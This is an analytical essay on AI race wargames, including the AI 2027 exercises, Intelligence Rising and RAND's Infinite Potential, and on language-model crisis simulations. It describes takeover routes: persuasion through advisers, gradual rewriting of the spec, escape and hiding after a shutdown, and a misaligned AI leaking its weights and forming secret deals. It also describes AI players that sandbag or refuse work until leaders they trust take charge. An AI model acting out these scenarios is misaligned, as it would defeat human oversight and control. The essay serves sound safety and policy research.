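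The two games cannot separate these causes because they differed in both. In the US-led game, the leading power was afraid and also proposed the deal. A third game in which a frightened American government waits for China to make the first offer would be more informative. The AI goals were also drawn separately for each session, so two sessions could not settle the matter in any case.

There is an independent reason to think it matters which country slows down. Kokotajlo now argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown also slows China, while a Chinese slowdown would presumably slow American research much less.

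Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but it had only nine months, or about three rounds, to do so. The Intelligence Rising teams that kept their agreements had usually built trust over years of game time. The late start leaves no player time to do this, and the player who needs to persuade a reluctant leader suffers most.

In the China-led game, conventional missiles also destroyed data centres at one point, and with them much of the world's stock of AI chips. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, more valuable. A strike meant to slow the race can therefore increase the reward for seizing the chip factories. For example, if the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds three a month, a month's production is 3% of the total. If a strike destroys 70 units, the same production is 10% of what remains.

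### AI advisers as a route to control

In the China-led game, the participant found that once AIs pass a certain level of capability, everyone who matters strategically has to have an AI adviser, presumably because a leader without one would fall behind. The AIs then used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals, without needing to defeat anyone's army. In these games, an AI can in effect take over by persuasion fairly early, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman.

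This AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. One of its goals was to follow its "spec", the developer's document on how its AI should behave, for which the players used OpenAI's published version. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow the spec, it put principles such as human rights above obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever operates it. The American labs tested the AI for misalignment and found none, because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct that it would not have committed.

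The participant worries that an AI with some wrong goals could be unsafe even if it obeys its spec and accepts correction. Humans write the spec, and if they take advice from the AI, they may revise it bit by bit until it reflects what the AI wants. The AI would not have to break a rule or visibly rebel. Human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the people approving the changes judge them independently of the AI.

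Because the spec had the AI respect the system prompt, it also became important, during a power struggle inside an American lab, who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. A small group of people with that control might have used the AI to win.

The participant was not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as they are in the exercises. The exercises cannot test this, because a person playing the AI is only as persuasive as that person. Any further persuasiveness has to come from the facilitator's ruling or from other players who agree to act as if the AI had convinced them. The game is a reasonable way to explore what highly persuasive advisers would do to a race, but the players have to assume that such advisers will exist.

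### One AI or millions

One critic responded to the account of the China-led game by objecting that the game had too few AIs. The critic argued that in today's systems, much of what an AI is trying to do comes from its system prompt and the surrounding software, and the spec works more as a limit on those goals. Copies with the same weights but different instructions are then different agents. The critic expects thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, so a game with one to four AIs would greatly exaggerate how easily AIs could act as a bloc. If the critic is right, takeover by a single AI looks much less likely, because other AIs would be equally capable and have different goals.

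Someone involved in the game replied that it did contain thousands or millions of AI factions, but that compute was very unevenly distributed among them. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had nearly the same system prompt, with a few variants that the company had designed to work together. They made up 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The remaining AIs could cause trouble or issue warnings, but had little power.

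The players also varied how widely people could use the best model. In one phase, the leading lab kept it private, and a single AI with nearly half the world's compute was far ahead of the others. In another, the general public had access to frontier AI. The public's AIs did not change the outcome much, though one player thought they could have mattered more if there had been a pause.

The reply answers the objection about numbers, since a million weak AIs do not balance one that runs on half the world's chips. It is less convincing about whether a company's AIs would act as one faction. The AI player in this game often had AIs with different system prompts come into conflict, so a faction's size depends on how uniformly a company instructs its copies and whether those copies work together. A company that gave each department's AIs their own instructions and rival objectives might have 50%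 of the compute but no single faction close to that size. The 20%, 50% and 90% figures also reflect the players' and organisers' assumptions about the future. They had to choose some distribution of compute, and a more even one would have produced a more multipolar game.

### Unplugging every server

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter The Real AI, took part in a game in Washington based on AI 2027. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI in their game went rogue openly, which gave them as clear a warning as they could have hoped for, and they responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

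The players still concluded that they had lost. The shutdown had taken them a few months to complete, and by then a very capable AI had escaped and was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, they largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand, whether by hacking, manipulating people or using a method none of them would think of.

This result is weaker than it first appears, because the AI had not taken over when play stopped. The players predicted that it would, and their prediction relied partly on a method that nobody could name. An AI on a few computers also lacks the large share of the world's compute that made the leading AI so strong in the China-led game. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the misaligned AI treats copying itself out of the data centre as a last resort, because escape would leave it with little compute,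 no excuse if the humans caught it and no powerful allies.

However, the shutdown had removed every AI that might have tracked down the escaped one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that if humans solve alignment, their AIs can compete for control just as hard as rogue AIs, so the side with more resources should win. In the Washington game, the humans had the resources but had switched off the AIs that could have used them. Krueger doubts that keeping those AIs running is the answer, since defending against one hidden AI might then mean giving other AIs more and more power, possibly forever. Both worries depend on how fast an escaped AI could gather compute with the world's data centres switched off, and the players did not get to find out.

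### AIs that refused

Some AI players did not try to take over, and others tried in ways nobody had planned for. In one game where all the AIs were misaligned, they refused to build more powerful successors because, like humans who fear AI, they did not think they could control them.

Sceptics replied that AIs would find it as hard to stop racing as people do. An AI that holds back may expect another company's AI to go ahead anyway, and developers will tend to select AIs whose beliefs make them productive researchers, including the belief that their methods for aligning a successor will work. Others thought AIs would find it easier to stop, since uncertainty about the danger is a large part of why humans keep racing, and more capable AIs should be less uncertain and better at coordinating. The exercise may make such restraint look easier than it is, because when one person plays all the AIs,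 that person alone can decide that they all agree to stop.

In another game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever the Western governments tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed the worst. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that they had been aiming for a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI. An AI that holds back for good reasons can look just like one that is hiding something, so players may attack or unplug an AI that is on their side.

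After the Trump administration took over the leading American company, a third AI refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. It was still willing to sabotage Chinese research. A player from what seems to be the same game said that the AI's goals matched its spec, which included human flourishing, but that it doubted whether the leadership shared them. This player thought the game was unrealistic because it had started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

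It is unclear who would hold control if the humans gave in to such a demand. The AI would be aligned and people would still run the company, but the AI would have approved those people.

### Three companies one month apart

AI 2027 and the exercise both begin with one dominant American company, which makes a single winner more likely. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail the leader, OpenBrain, by only one month, and China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. This scenario follows the same timeline as AI 2027, but it is a story one writer worked out with the group's help, not a game that anyone played. The writer also assumed that a misaligned AI would resist being shut down, that alignment is slightly easier and that the US government is somewhat more competent.

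OpenBrain's one-month lead grows over the summer as AI speeds up its research, but it still loses the American project to Elaris, which began the year a month behind, because of a government order. By September OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and expects the humans to find out. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, a move the organisers had never seen in a game, and then forms a secret alliance with DeepCent's AI. Evidence against Agent-4 leaks to the press, Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the White House orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The president then makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris, whose own AI, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned.

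Agent-4 survives by spreading copies of itself and offering its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. Agent-4 gains influence over weapons and helps terrorist groups start making viruses. But it and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they know they will soon fall behind because of America's compute. After an Iranian drone strike on an Elaris data centre fails to start a world war, they offer Elara-3 a deal.

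The three AIs divide the universe beyond Earth. The Chinese AI gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two tell their host governments only about the public part of the deal, an arms control treaty. The AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the private bargain. It runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2028. Decades later, Elara-3 has helped overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and the remaining countries have joined a world government under American leadership.

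The American-led bloc wins on Earth, and China's government loses everything because its own AI betrayed it. No single actor wins the universe as a whole, since three AIs hold shares of it that Consensus-1 protects. Close competition between companies has therefore prevented a single overall winner, but it has not left several independent powers on Earth.

The misaligned AIs get three quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war, whereas China got nothing from its weaker position in the China-led game. The AIs do better because they can threaten mass death and do not fear retaliation, while Elara-3 cares about human lives and would rather accept a small share than risk everything. If bargaining works this way, China's player might have gained more by threatening American data centres early, though at a much greater risk of war.

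The writer attributes the better outcome partly to competition. Rival companies rush their products to market, so the public sees what AI can do and governments react sooner. Having more developers also raises the chance that at least one gets alignment right, as well as the chance that at least one gets it wrong. But Elaris succeeds partly because the writer is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

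The ending resembles the less catastrophic of AI 2027's two endings, which surprised the writer. Versions without Consensus-1, or with a Consensus-1 that protected many nations, ran into problems, and the writer could not tell whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination. The writer also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war and an attempted AI takeover, but let the deal hold largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo thought the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything".

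## Crisis games with other rules, and what a set of games can show

In most of RAND's games about advanced AI, all the players are on the same side, so nobody can win. These games cover a similar subject to Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercises, so comparing them with those exercises helps to separate the effects of the rules from the effects of a race.

RAND also has two games about rivalry between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) is about a game in which national leaders develop AGI and bring it into their societies amid economic, military and cultural challenges. Intelligence Rising typically stops when teams deploy RTAI, but the leaders in Tsunami also have to govern with the technology. In a game of this kind, a state could reach AGI first and then handle it badly at home.

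The other game, Breakwater, is about attacks meant to slow a rival down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's main questions: when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force against the other's AI industry, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players take, and what keeps the rivalry stable. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses, and early plays of a new game can't support much more than that.

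### Advising one president

RAND's largest series is Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND says the team ran 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, and that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Later publications cover more sessions, including 26 games that RAND ran across five scenarios between June 2025 and February 2026. Another RAND publication also covers 26 games and includes one of the same scenarios, so adding the totals would probably count some games twice.

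A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the standard version they form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. An expert briefs the players at the start of each of the two turns.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis game in which AI agents escape human control. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have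 spread worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals.

This format cannot produce a winner. Nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI, so no rival can profit from an American mistake. The players recommend actions to the president, but nobody decides whether those actions work. RAND also wrote the second turn in advance, so a group that wants to shut down every data centre on the first day gets essentially the same news a week later as a group that wants to wait. The AI agents spread in all four runs because the script required it, so the runs are not evidence that real agents would spread.

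These sessions barely qualify as wargames if a wargame needs players whose decisions affect what happens next, and RAND uses both "game" and "exercise" for them. But the format suits its purpose, which is to learn what officials would ask for in the first hours of a crisis. Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises.

### What the advisers lacked

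The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought had carried out the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while mobilising against it.

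An AI attempting a takeover might gain time if it could make its first attack look Chinese, while the two governments prepared to fight each other. It would not need superhuman weapons to do this. The runs cannot show how much time it would gain, since the script reveals the culprit after a week.

The next problem was shutting systems down. In the Washington game that Krueger described, players unplugged the world's servers within a few months. The RAND players were thinking more about robots, vehicles and infrastructure than servers, but in all four runs they questioned whether the US government could carry out a wide shutdown even at home. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would need help from manufacturers, many of them foreign. Some players thought that only a switch physically built into each machine would work. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had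 probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to organise the shutdown. If the RAND players are right, Krueger's facilitator made the shutdown too easy.

Even with a rogue AI loose, at least some players in every run also wanted to go on developing AI, because they expected to need it for cyberdefence. These players would have objected to the shutdown in Washington because, as Christiano's argument suggests, it disarms the defenders too.

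Governments can also be slow because nobody is clearly in charge. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to choose a response in time for it to help. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends clarifying who has authority to act and naming a lead for campaigns that cross state lines. In Intelligence Rising, the US government was slow partly because the rules gave it only two actions per turn. The RAND players had no such limit and still could not decide quickly. This gives some independent support to the idea that a government would react late to a company or rival pulling ahead.

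*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the scenario closest to a race. China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have it already and asks Washington for support. Girven summarises six runs, whose common themes included the need for credible technical verification and for the ability to act quickly. Verification matters in a race because a government that can't check the company's claim doesn't know whether its country is ahead. Players who disagreed about what the winner gets might also disagree about how hard to race, but the rules of most race games fix the prize, so players can't dispute it.

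Opinions about company power also seem to depend on the scenario. Players of Intelligence Rising often objected to the idea that one firm could become rich enough to capture the future. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games about economic disruption, in which players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. These were different players, but the RAND players had also just spent two hours on mass unemployment and falling tax revenue, which makes it easier to imagine a company outgrowing its government.

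### Seven design choices

The table compares the three formats on the choices most likely to affect who ends up in control.

| Design choice | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise | Infinite Potential (Robot Insurgency) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may win | Any team, and several can succeed together | Any actor, including the AI | Nobody |
| Does AI improve regardless of play? | Mostly no: teams invest talent and roll dice | Yes, unless players interrupt the schedule | Yes, the script fixes it |
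| Starting point | Years before RTAI | About nine months before superintelligence | After the attack has begun |
| Developers | Two companies with players, others as outside events | One dominant American company, with China running a stolen copy | None with a player |
| Does the AI have a player? | No | Yes | No |
| Who adjudicates | Dice and the facilitator | The facilitator | Nobody |
| When play stops | Usually once teams deploy RTAI | After about eight rounds | After two turns, a week apart |

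Giving each team its own victory condition makes domination by one state or company more likely, because each team then has a reason to stop the others even when it could accept their success. A rule under which all teams win or lose together would make a negotiated pause more likely. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small test with AI players in which a border crisis stayed peaceful until the designers gave one side an explicit objective.

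When AI improves on a fixed schedule, endings that involve superintelligence, including AI takeover, become more likely. A pause then requires players to propose it, agree on it and keep to it for the rest of the session. If progress instead requires investment every turn, a pause is still difficult, but the race can slow simply because players neglect to invest.

Starting a game late favours whoever leads at the beginning, because a runner-up with three rounds left can't build a research base or earn anybody's trust. It also makes war more likely, because an attack is one of the few moves that can still change the ranking before the game ends. Starting years earlier gives treaties a better chance. It also makes ties more common, because the runner-up has time to steal or copy what it lacks.

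The number of developers affects how often anyone gets a long lead. Suppose that each of *n* developers finishes at a random moment within the same 24 months, independently of the others. The chance that the first finishes more than six months before the second is (1 − 6/24)ⁿ, which is 56% for two developers, 24% for five and 6% for ten. Real developers copy each other, which narrows the gaps, and research feedback could widen them. But under these assumptions, a designer who includes two developers instead of five more than doubles the chance of a long lead before any player makes a decision.

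Giving the AI a player makes AI takeover more likely, because that player has four hours to look for a way to use the role. Without an AI player, nobody at the table is planning an AI takeover. If one person plays several AIs, a bargain among them also becomes more likely, because the same person negotiates for all of them.

A facilitator with wide discretion favours the endings they find plausible. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* gives an example from an Intelligence Rising session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator made that connection himself, though he may be right and many analysts would agree. Anyone citing China's moves against Taiwan in these games as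 evidence about Chinese decisions should ask how often the facilitator had raised the possibility first.

Ending a game when teams deploy RTAI makes a multipolar result more likely, because no team has yet had time to turn a lead into control. A predictable last round encourages attacks, because the attacker never faces the consequences. Designers could easily weaken that effect by having the facilitator roll a die at the end of each late turn and stop the game only on a one. An attacker would then have a five-in-six chance of having to play through the retaliation.

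### What 43 games can prove

No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, but a true rate of up to about 7%, or one game in 14, is compatible with that result at the usual 95% level of confidence. If teams delay in a share *p* of games and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 games is (1 − *p*)⁴³, which is about 4% for *p* = 7% and smaller for any higher rate. Dividing three by the number of games gives roughly the same limit, since 3/43 is about 0.07.

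The shortcut assumes that the facilitators gave players the chance to delay in every game, and they did in almost all. If they did so in 38, for example, the limit rises to 8%. The correction is much larger for events that need a rare opportunity. Agreements to slow down or to build RTAI jointly occurred in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke them. If there had been five such agreements and all had failed, the true share of agreements that hold could still be as high as 45%. That figure comes from the exact calculation (1 − 0.05^(1/5)), because the shortcut is too crude for so few cases.

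The games were not independent either. Three people facilitated them, and one who is sceptical of treaties will bring that scepticism to every session. Survey researchers correct for such clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and ρ is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. With about 14 games each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.3, so the 43 games provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The limit for a delay then rises from 7% to 16%. The value of ρ is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

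Even the corrected figure applies only to this game, with these rules and this kind of player. Another thousand sessions without a delay would lower the upper limit to 0.3%, but they would not show what a real company would do, because they would have the same safety roll and the same final turn.

Comparing two versions of a game, as Goldblum and Reddie did by randomly assigning players, avoids part of this problem but requires many games. If a single actor won 30% of games under one rule and 50% under another, researchers would need about 93 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An average Intelligence Rising game lasts around four and a half hours, so the comparison would take more than 800 hours of play, four times what its facilitators managed in almost four years. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, small runs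 with uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming, and most of the self-described analytic games reviewed for it did not include enough control games or account adequately for bias.

RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency could not have supported such a comparison, and Smith and colleagues do not attempt one. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible if the aim is to collect ideas, but the four groups therefore did not respond to exactly the same crisis.

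### Who plays, and for what stakes

People who agree to play an AI crisis game are more likely than most to expect such a crisis. Many Intelligence Rising players already worked on AI or its governance, or were training to. RAND recruits more widely, but its list for Robot Insurgency began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy and grew through recommendations and expressions of interest. Of the 50 players in the game's four runs, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the same run. The other 33 were analysts, and in one run nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

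This is hard to correct for because the bias could go either way. Players who worry about AI takeover may propose a pause sooner than a real cabinet would, which makes takeover rarer in the game. They probably also play the AI as more dangerous, since they have read about how one might escape. Running the same scenario with sceptics in half the seats would show which effect is larger. Smith and colleagues flag topics that came up in only one or two runs but don't identify those runs, so their findings can't show whether the officials reasoned differently from the analysts.

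Players also face no real consequences, so games may exaggerate how often leaders would order a nuclear strike. They may exaggerate restraint for the same reason. A player who gives up the lead in a pause loses no fortune, election or country, while a real chief executive might lose the company. The successful pauses in these games therefore deserve as much suspicion as the wars. RAND avoids part of the problem by asking for only light role-play, in which players represent a department's interests but needn't imitate any real office holder, so their decisions are closer to advice than to a simulation of how leaders would behave.

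The designers of Intelligence Rising also facilitated its games and later interpreted them, largely from memory. RAND keeps better records. A dedicated notetaker attends each session, and analysts then look for themes across the notes. But they still choose which themes matter, and they also chose the crisis. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control of AI. One simple check would be to give a written account of each disputed move to a second facilitator who didn't know the original ruling. If the two often disagreed about whether an AI's escape or a cyberattack succeeded, the endings would depend more on who was facilitating than on what the players did.

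### What one game is enough for

None of these problems affects a game's ability to reveal something new. One session is enough to show that a sequence of moves is possible under the rules, and an analyst can then ask whether it is possible in reality. Smith and colleagues defend their method on these grounds. Citing an essay by the policy scholar Edward Parson, they argue that games are useful when people do not yet know which factors matter in a problem or how they are related. A statistical model can't help at that stage, because somebody first has to decide what to put into it.

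Games are good at turning up unexpected possibilities because the other players have their own aims. An analyst writing alone about a treaty would probably assume that both governments read it. In the game that China won, the American player signed a draft without noticing that it no longer banned hacking. Another player, in the role of an AI, came up with an aligned AI that deliberately underperforms and frightens its own side, which few people would have predicted. These cases don't show how often such things would happen, but they give treaty drafters and AI developers something specific to check. Avin and colleagues similarly present role-play as a way for organisations to think about strategic mistakes that they can still avoid.

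The incentives that players discover can also hold up outside the game. For example, a government would respond to a Chinese attack and to a rogue AI in incompatible ways, and a runner-up would have reason to attack a leader that doesn't guarantee its independence. Anyone can check this reasoning without trusting the RAND players or counting the sessions. But Bartels's warning about open role-play applies to judgments of how strong these incentives would be, because a vivid session can convince players of a wrong lesson as firmly as a right one.

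Smith and colleagues plan to change what players have available in future runs, perhaps by letting them trace the attack quickly or by having the government invest in protecting infrastructure beforehand. If groups that know the culprit on the first day still disagree about whether to confront China or work with it, tracing the attack faster would not be enough to prevent the dangerous delay.

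## Experiments with language models as players

Language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can play the same race game a hundred times, which groups of people rarely have time to do. Researchers can therefore run a game many times, change one rule and run it again to find out whether that rule produces a particular ending. Most of these experiments simulate military crises, not AI races. They provide evidence about how rules shape endings, but not about who would win a race to build AI.

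In an early experiment described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI agents run eight nations. All five models they tried escalated in some way, even when the scenario started out neutral and peaceful options were available. Later experiments suggest that escalation depends more on the rules than this result implied.

### Nuclear crises that always have a winner

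In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Any nuclear move, even a threat, had a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme by accident.

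Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. His count seems to include every move from a limited strike upwards, and two of those moves only threaten a larger attack, so the true figure may be slightly lower. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, including surrender. The mildest move a model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 7% of moves.

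The scoring explains much of the lack of concessions. A single score, called territory, records who is ahead. The side that makes the more aggressive move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A side wins outright when it is five points ahead, and if time runs out first, whoever is ahead wins. A model that makes a concession therefore loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much, and it gets almost nothing in return, because the score does not count lives. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either may be true, but a player that only wanted to win would also avoid concessions under these rules. The models did not see the numerical value of each move, but they followed the territory score. Claude wrote that it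 was "close to total victory" when it was almost four points ahead.

Payne also reports that every game had a decisive winner, about nine in ten by knockout. In one game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The final score was less than half a point from zero. This counted as a win, though most people would call it a stalemate, because the rules allow a stalemate only if the score is exactly level or both sides launch an all-out nuclear attack on the same turn.

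The wording of the scenarios mattered too. In one, both sides were told that the enemy was about to launch a massive strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In others, a rising power challenged a declining one, and in every such game the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. Payne counts this as support for the theory that states fight when they think they are about to lose their chance. However, Claude wrote that the scenario explicitly included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been repeating their instructions.

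Deadlines seemed to make the biggest difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a contest for mineral deposits, the side with more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and chose a nuclear strike, writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, often with higher stakes, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

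The rules rewarded escalation, but how far a game escalated also depended on which models were playing. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2's uneventful 40-turn game against itself used the same scenario.

### Giving one side an objective

In the border-crisis test in War on the Rocks, the designers expected similar violence but did not get it at first. The two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, set their own goals and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they avoided war over several turns, although there were nuclear demonstrations. The designers then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the two states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned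 nuclear.

The game's designers suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead attribute it to the texts models learn from, which contain much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises calm down. The designers admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right from three versions with "just a few runs each". Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since players could freely choose both their goals and their moves, and the designers do not know which difference mattered.

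The change from their own second version to their third is easier to interpret because only the objective was new. But if Red kept its tactical weapons in the third version, the objective might be dangerous only for a player that has them. A fourth version with the objective but without the weapons would test this. Both explanations could also be true, since a model trained on a lot of text about nuclear coercion may use it only when coercion would serve its objective.

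Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, offer better-controlled evidence that objectives matter, with 80 simulated games for each set of instructions. The models advised a US president during a fictional confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In some games, the briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation of the crisis. GPT-3.5 recommended firing at the Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them, and GPT-4 chose two of the options for holding fire less often. Objectives can therefore make a model more aggressive even when they include avoiding escalation, presumably because the model gives more weight to those ranked higher.

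### Changing one rule at a time

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to isolate the effect of each rule. In each period, two players each choose whether to attack or do nothing. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks, so no one can retaliate in a later period.

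Chupilkin ran each of four versions of the game 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war, almost always in the first period. The share was 42.5% when the models could send each other public messages, and 81.3% with three players instead of two. When the models were told that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war.

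The effect of the known ending is the most relevant to AI race games. All four versions had a limit of ten periods, and Chupilkin changed only whether the models knew about it. In the last period, a player has no future cooperation to protect, so it attacks. Its opponent expects this and attacks one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Teams in Intelligence Rising also know roughly when their game will end, and some of their late attacks may have the same cause.

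Adding a third player may make war more likely mostly because there is one more player who could attack. If two equally peaceful players decide independently and keep the peace in 35% of games, each refrains from attacking about 59% of the time. Three such players would all refrain in only 21% of games, so there would be war in 79%, close to the 81.3% that Chupilkin observed. The models did write more about pre-emption and vulnerability in three-player games, so fear may also have played some part. The calculation also ignores the large differences Chupilkin found in how warlike the models were. In a race with more developers, an attack may be more likely even if no developer becomes more aggressive.

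Wars can become less common without single winners becoming less common. In the basic version, about half the wars were one-sided, so roughly a third of all games ended with one player striking and the other doing nothing. Messages prevented many wars, but most of the remaining wars were one-sided. If three quarters of them were, 32% of all games would still have ended with an unanswered attack, about the same share as before. An experiment about AI races would need to record who ends up in control as well as how often the players fight.

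### Can models stand in for people?

Lamparth and colleagues ran their US–China crisis game with both human experts and language models. In the latest version of the study, 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia played in 48 teams. The humans and the models played separately, and each team chose from 21 possible actions over two moves. Nobody played China, and nothing a team did in the first move affected the second, so the study compares the advice that humans and models gave rather than the outcomes of that advice.

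Overall, the models' choices looked much more like the experts' than like random ones. For 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In an earlier conference version with 107 experts in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues found 13 such matches for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. The increase is surprising because a larger sample should reveal more small differences. Some of the original differences may have been noise. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the most matches in both versions, so neither supports the idea that a more advanced model must play more like a person.

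The simulated teams also deliberated less like people. One model wrote the conversation for a whole team, and its characters made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told them to debate. Longer conversations led to more aggressive advice. Whether the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team chose.

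The outcome of an AI race game depends heavily on differences between players. In the AI 2027 exercises, a pause held when a frightened American leader proposed it. An experiment will miss that effect if the model playing the leader behaves the same however frightened it is told to be. Newer models may follow such descriptions better than the old ones in Lamparth's study, but Payne found that each model kept its own style whether it played his cautious leader or his erratic one.

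### Models in charge of AI companies

One open-source prototype simulates an AI race by having Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that built it. Each turn represents a year, in which a company takes up to two actions, such as buying compute, investing money, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor's influence. Panels of models check the proposed actions and score the results. In dozens of games, the designers never saw a "dominant win", which they define as one company finishing with at least twice the runner-up's score.

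These games are weak evidence against single winners, because they lasted only three turns. A company that starts level with its closest rival would need to outgrow it by 26% a year to have twice its score after three years. The rules also cap the compute each country can use for AI and do not let companies steal models or attack rivals. All players can talk to each other and always tell the truth about their actions. A longer game with secrecy and research feedback might end very differently.

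The prototype's scoring affected how the companies behaved. Part of a company's score came from its resources and part from a panel's judgement of how well aligned its conduct was. The models bought more compute and invested more when the designers gave more weight to resources, and were more honest with each other and more restrained when alignment counted for more. This agrees with the results from the military games, though the designers regard their findings as preliminary.

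*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler race between two to five companies. In each round, a company develops AI either safely, which moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which moves it one and a half steps and also earns more money. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players don't know which round will be the last. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, shared only in an exact tie. But the more often it chose unsafe development, the more likely it is to suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned.

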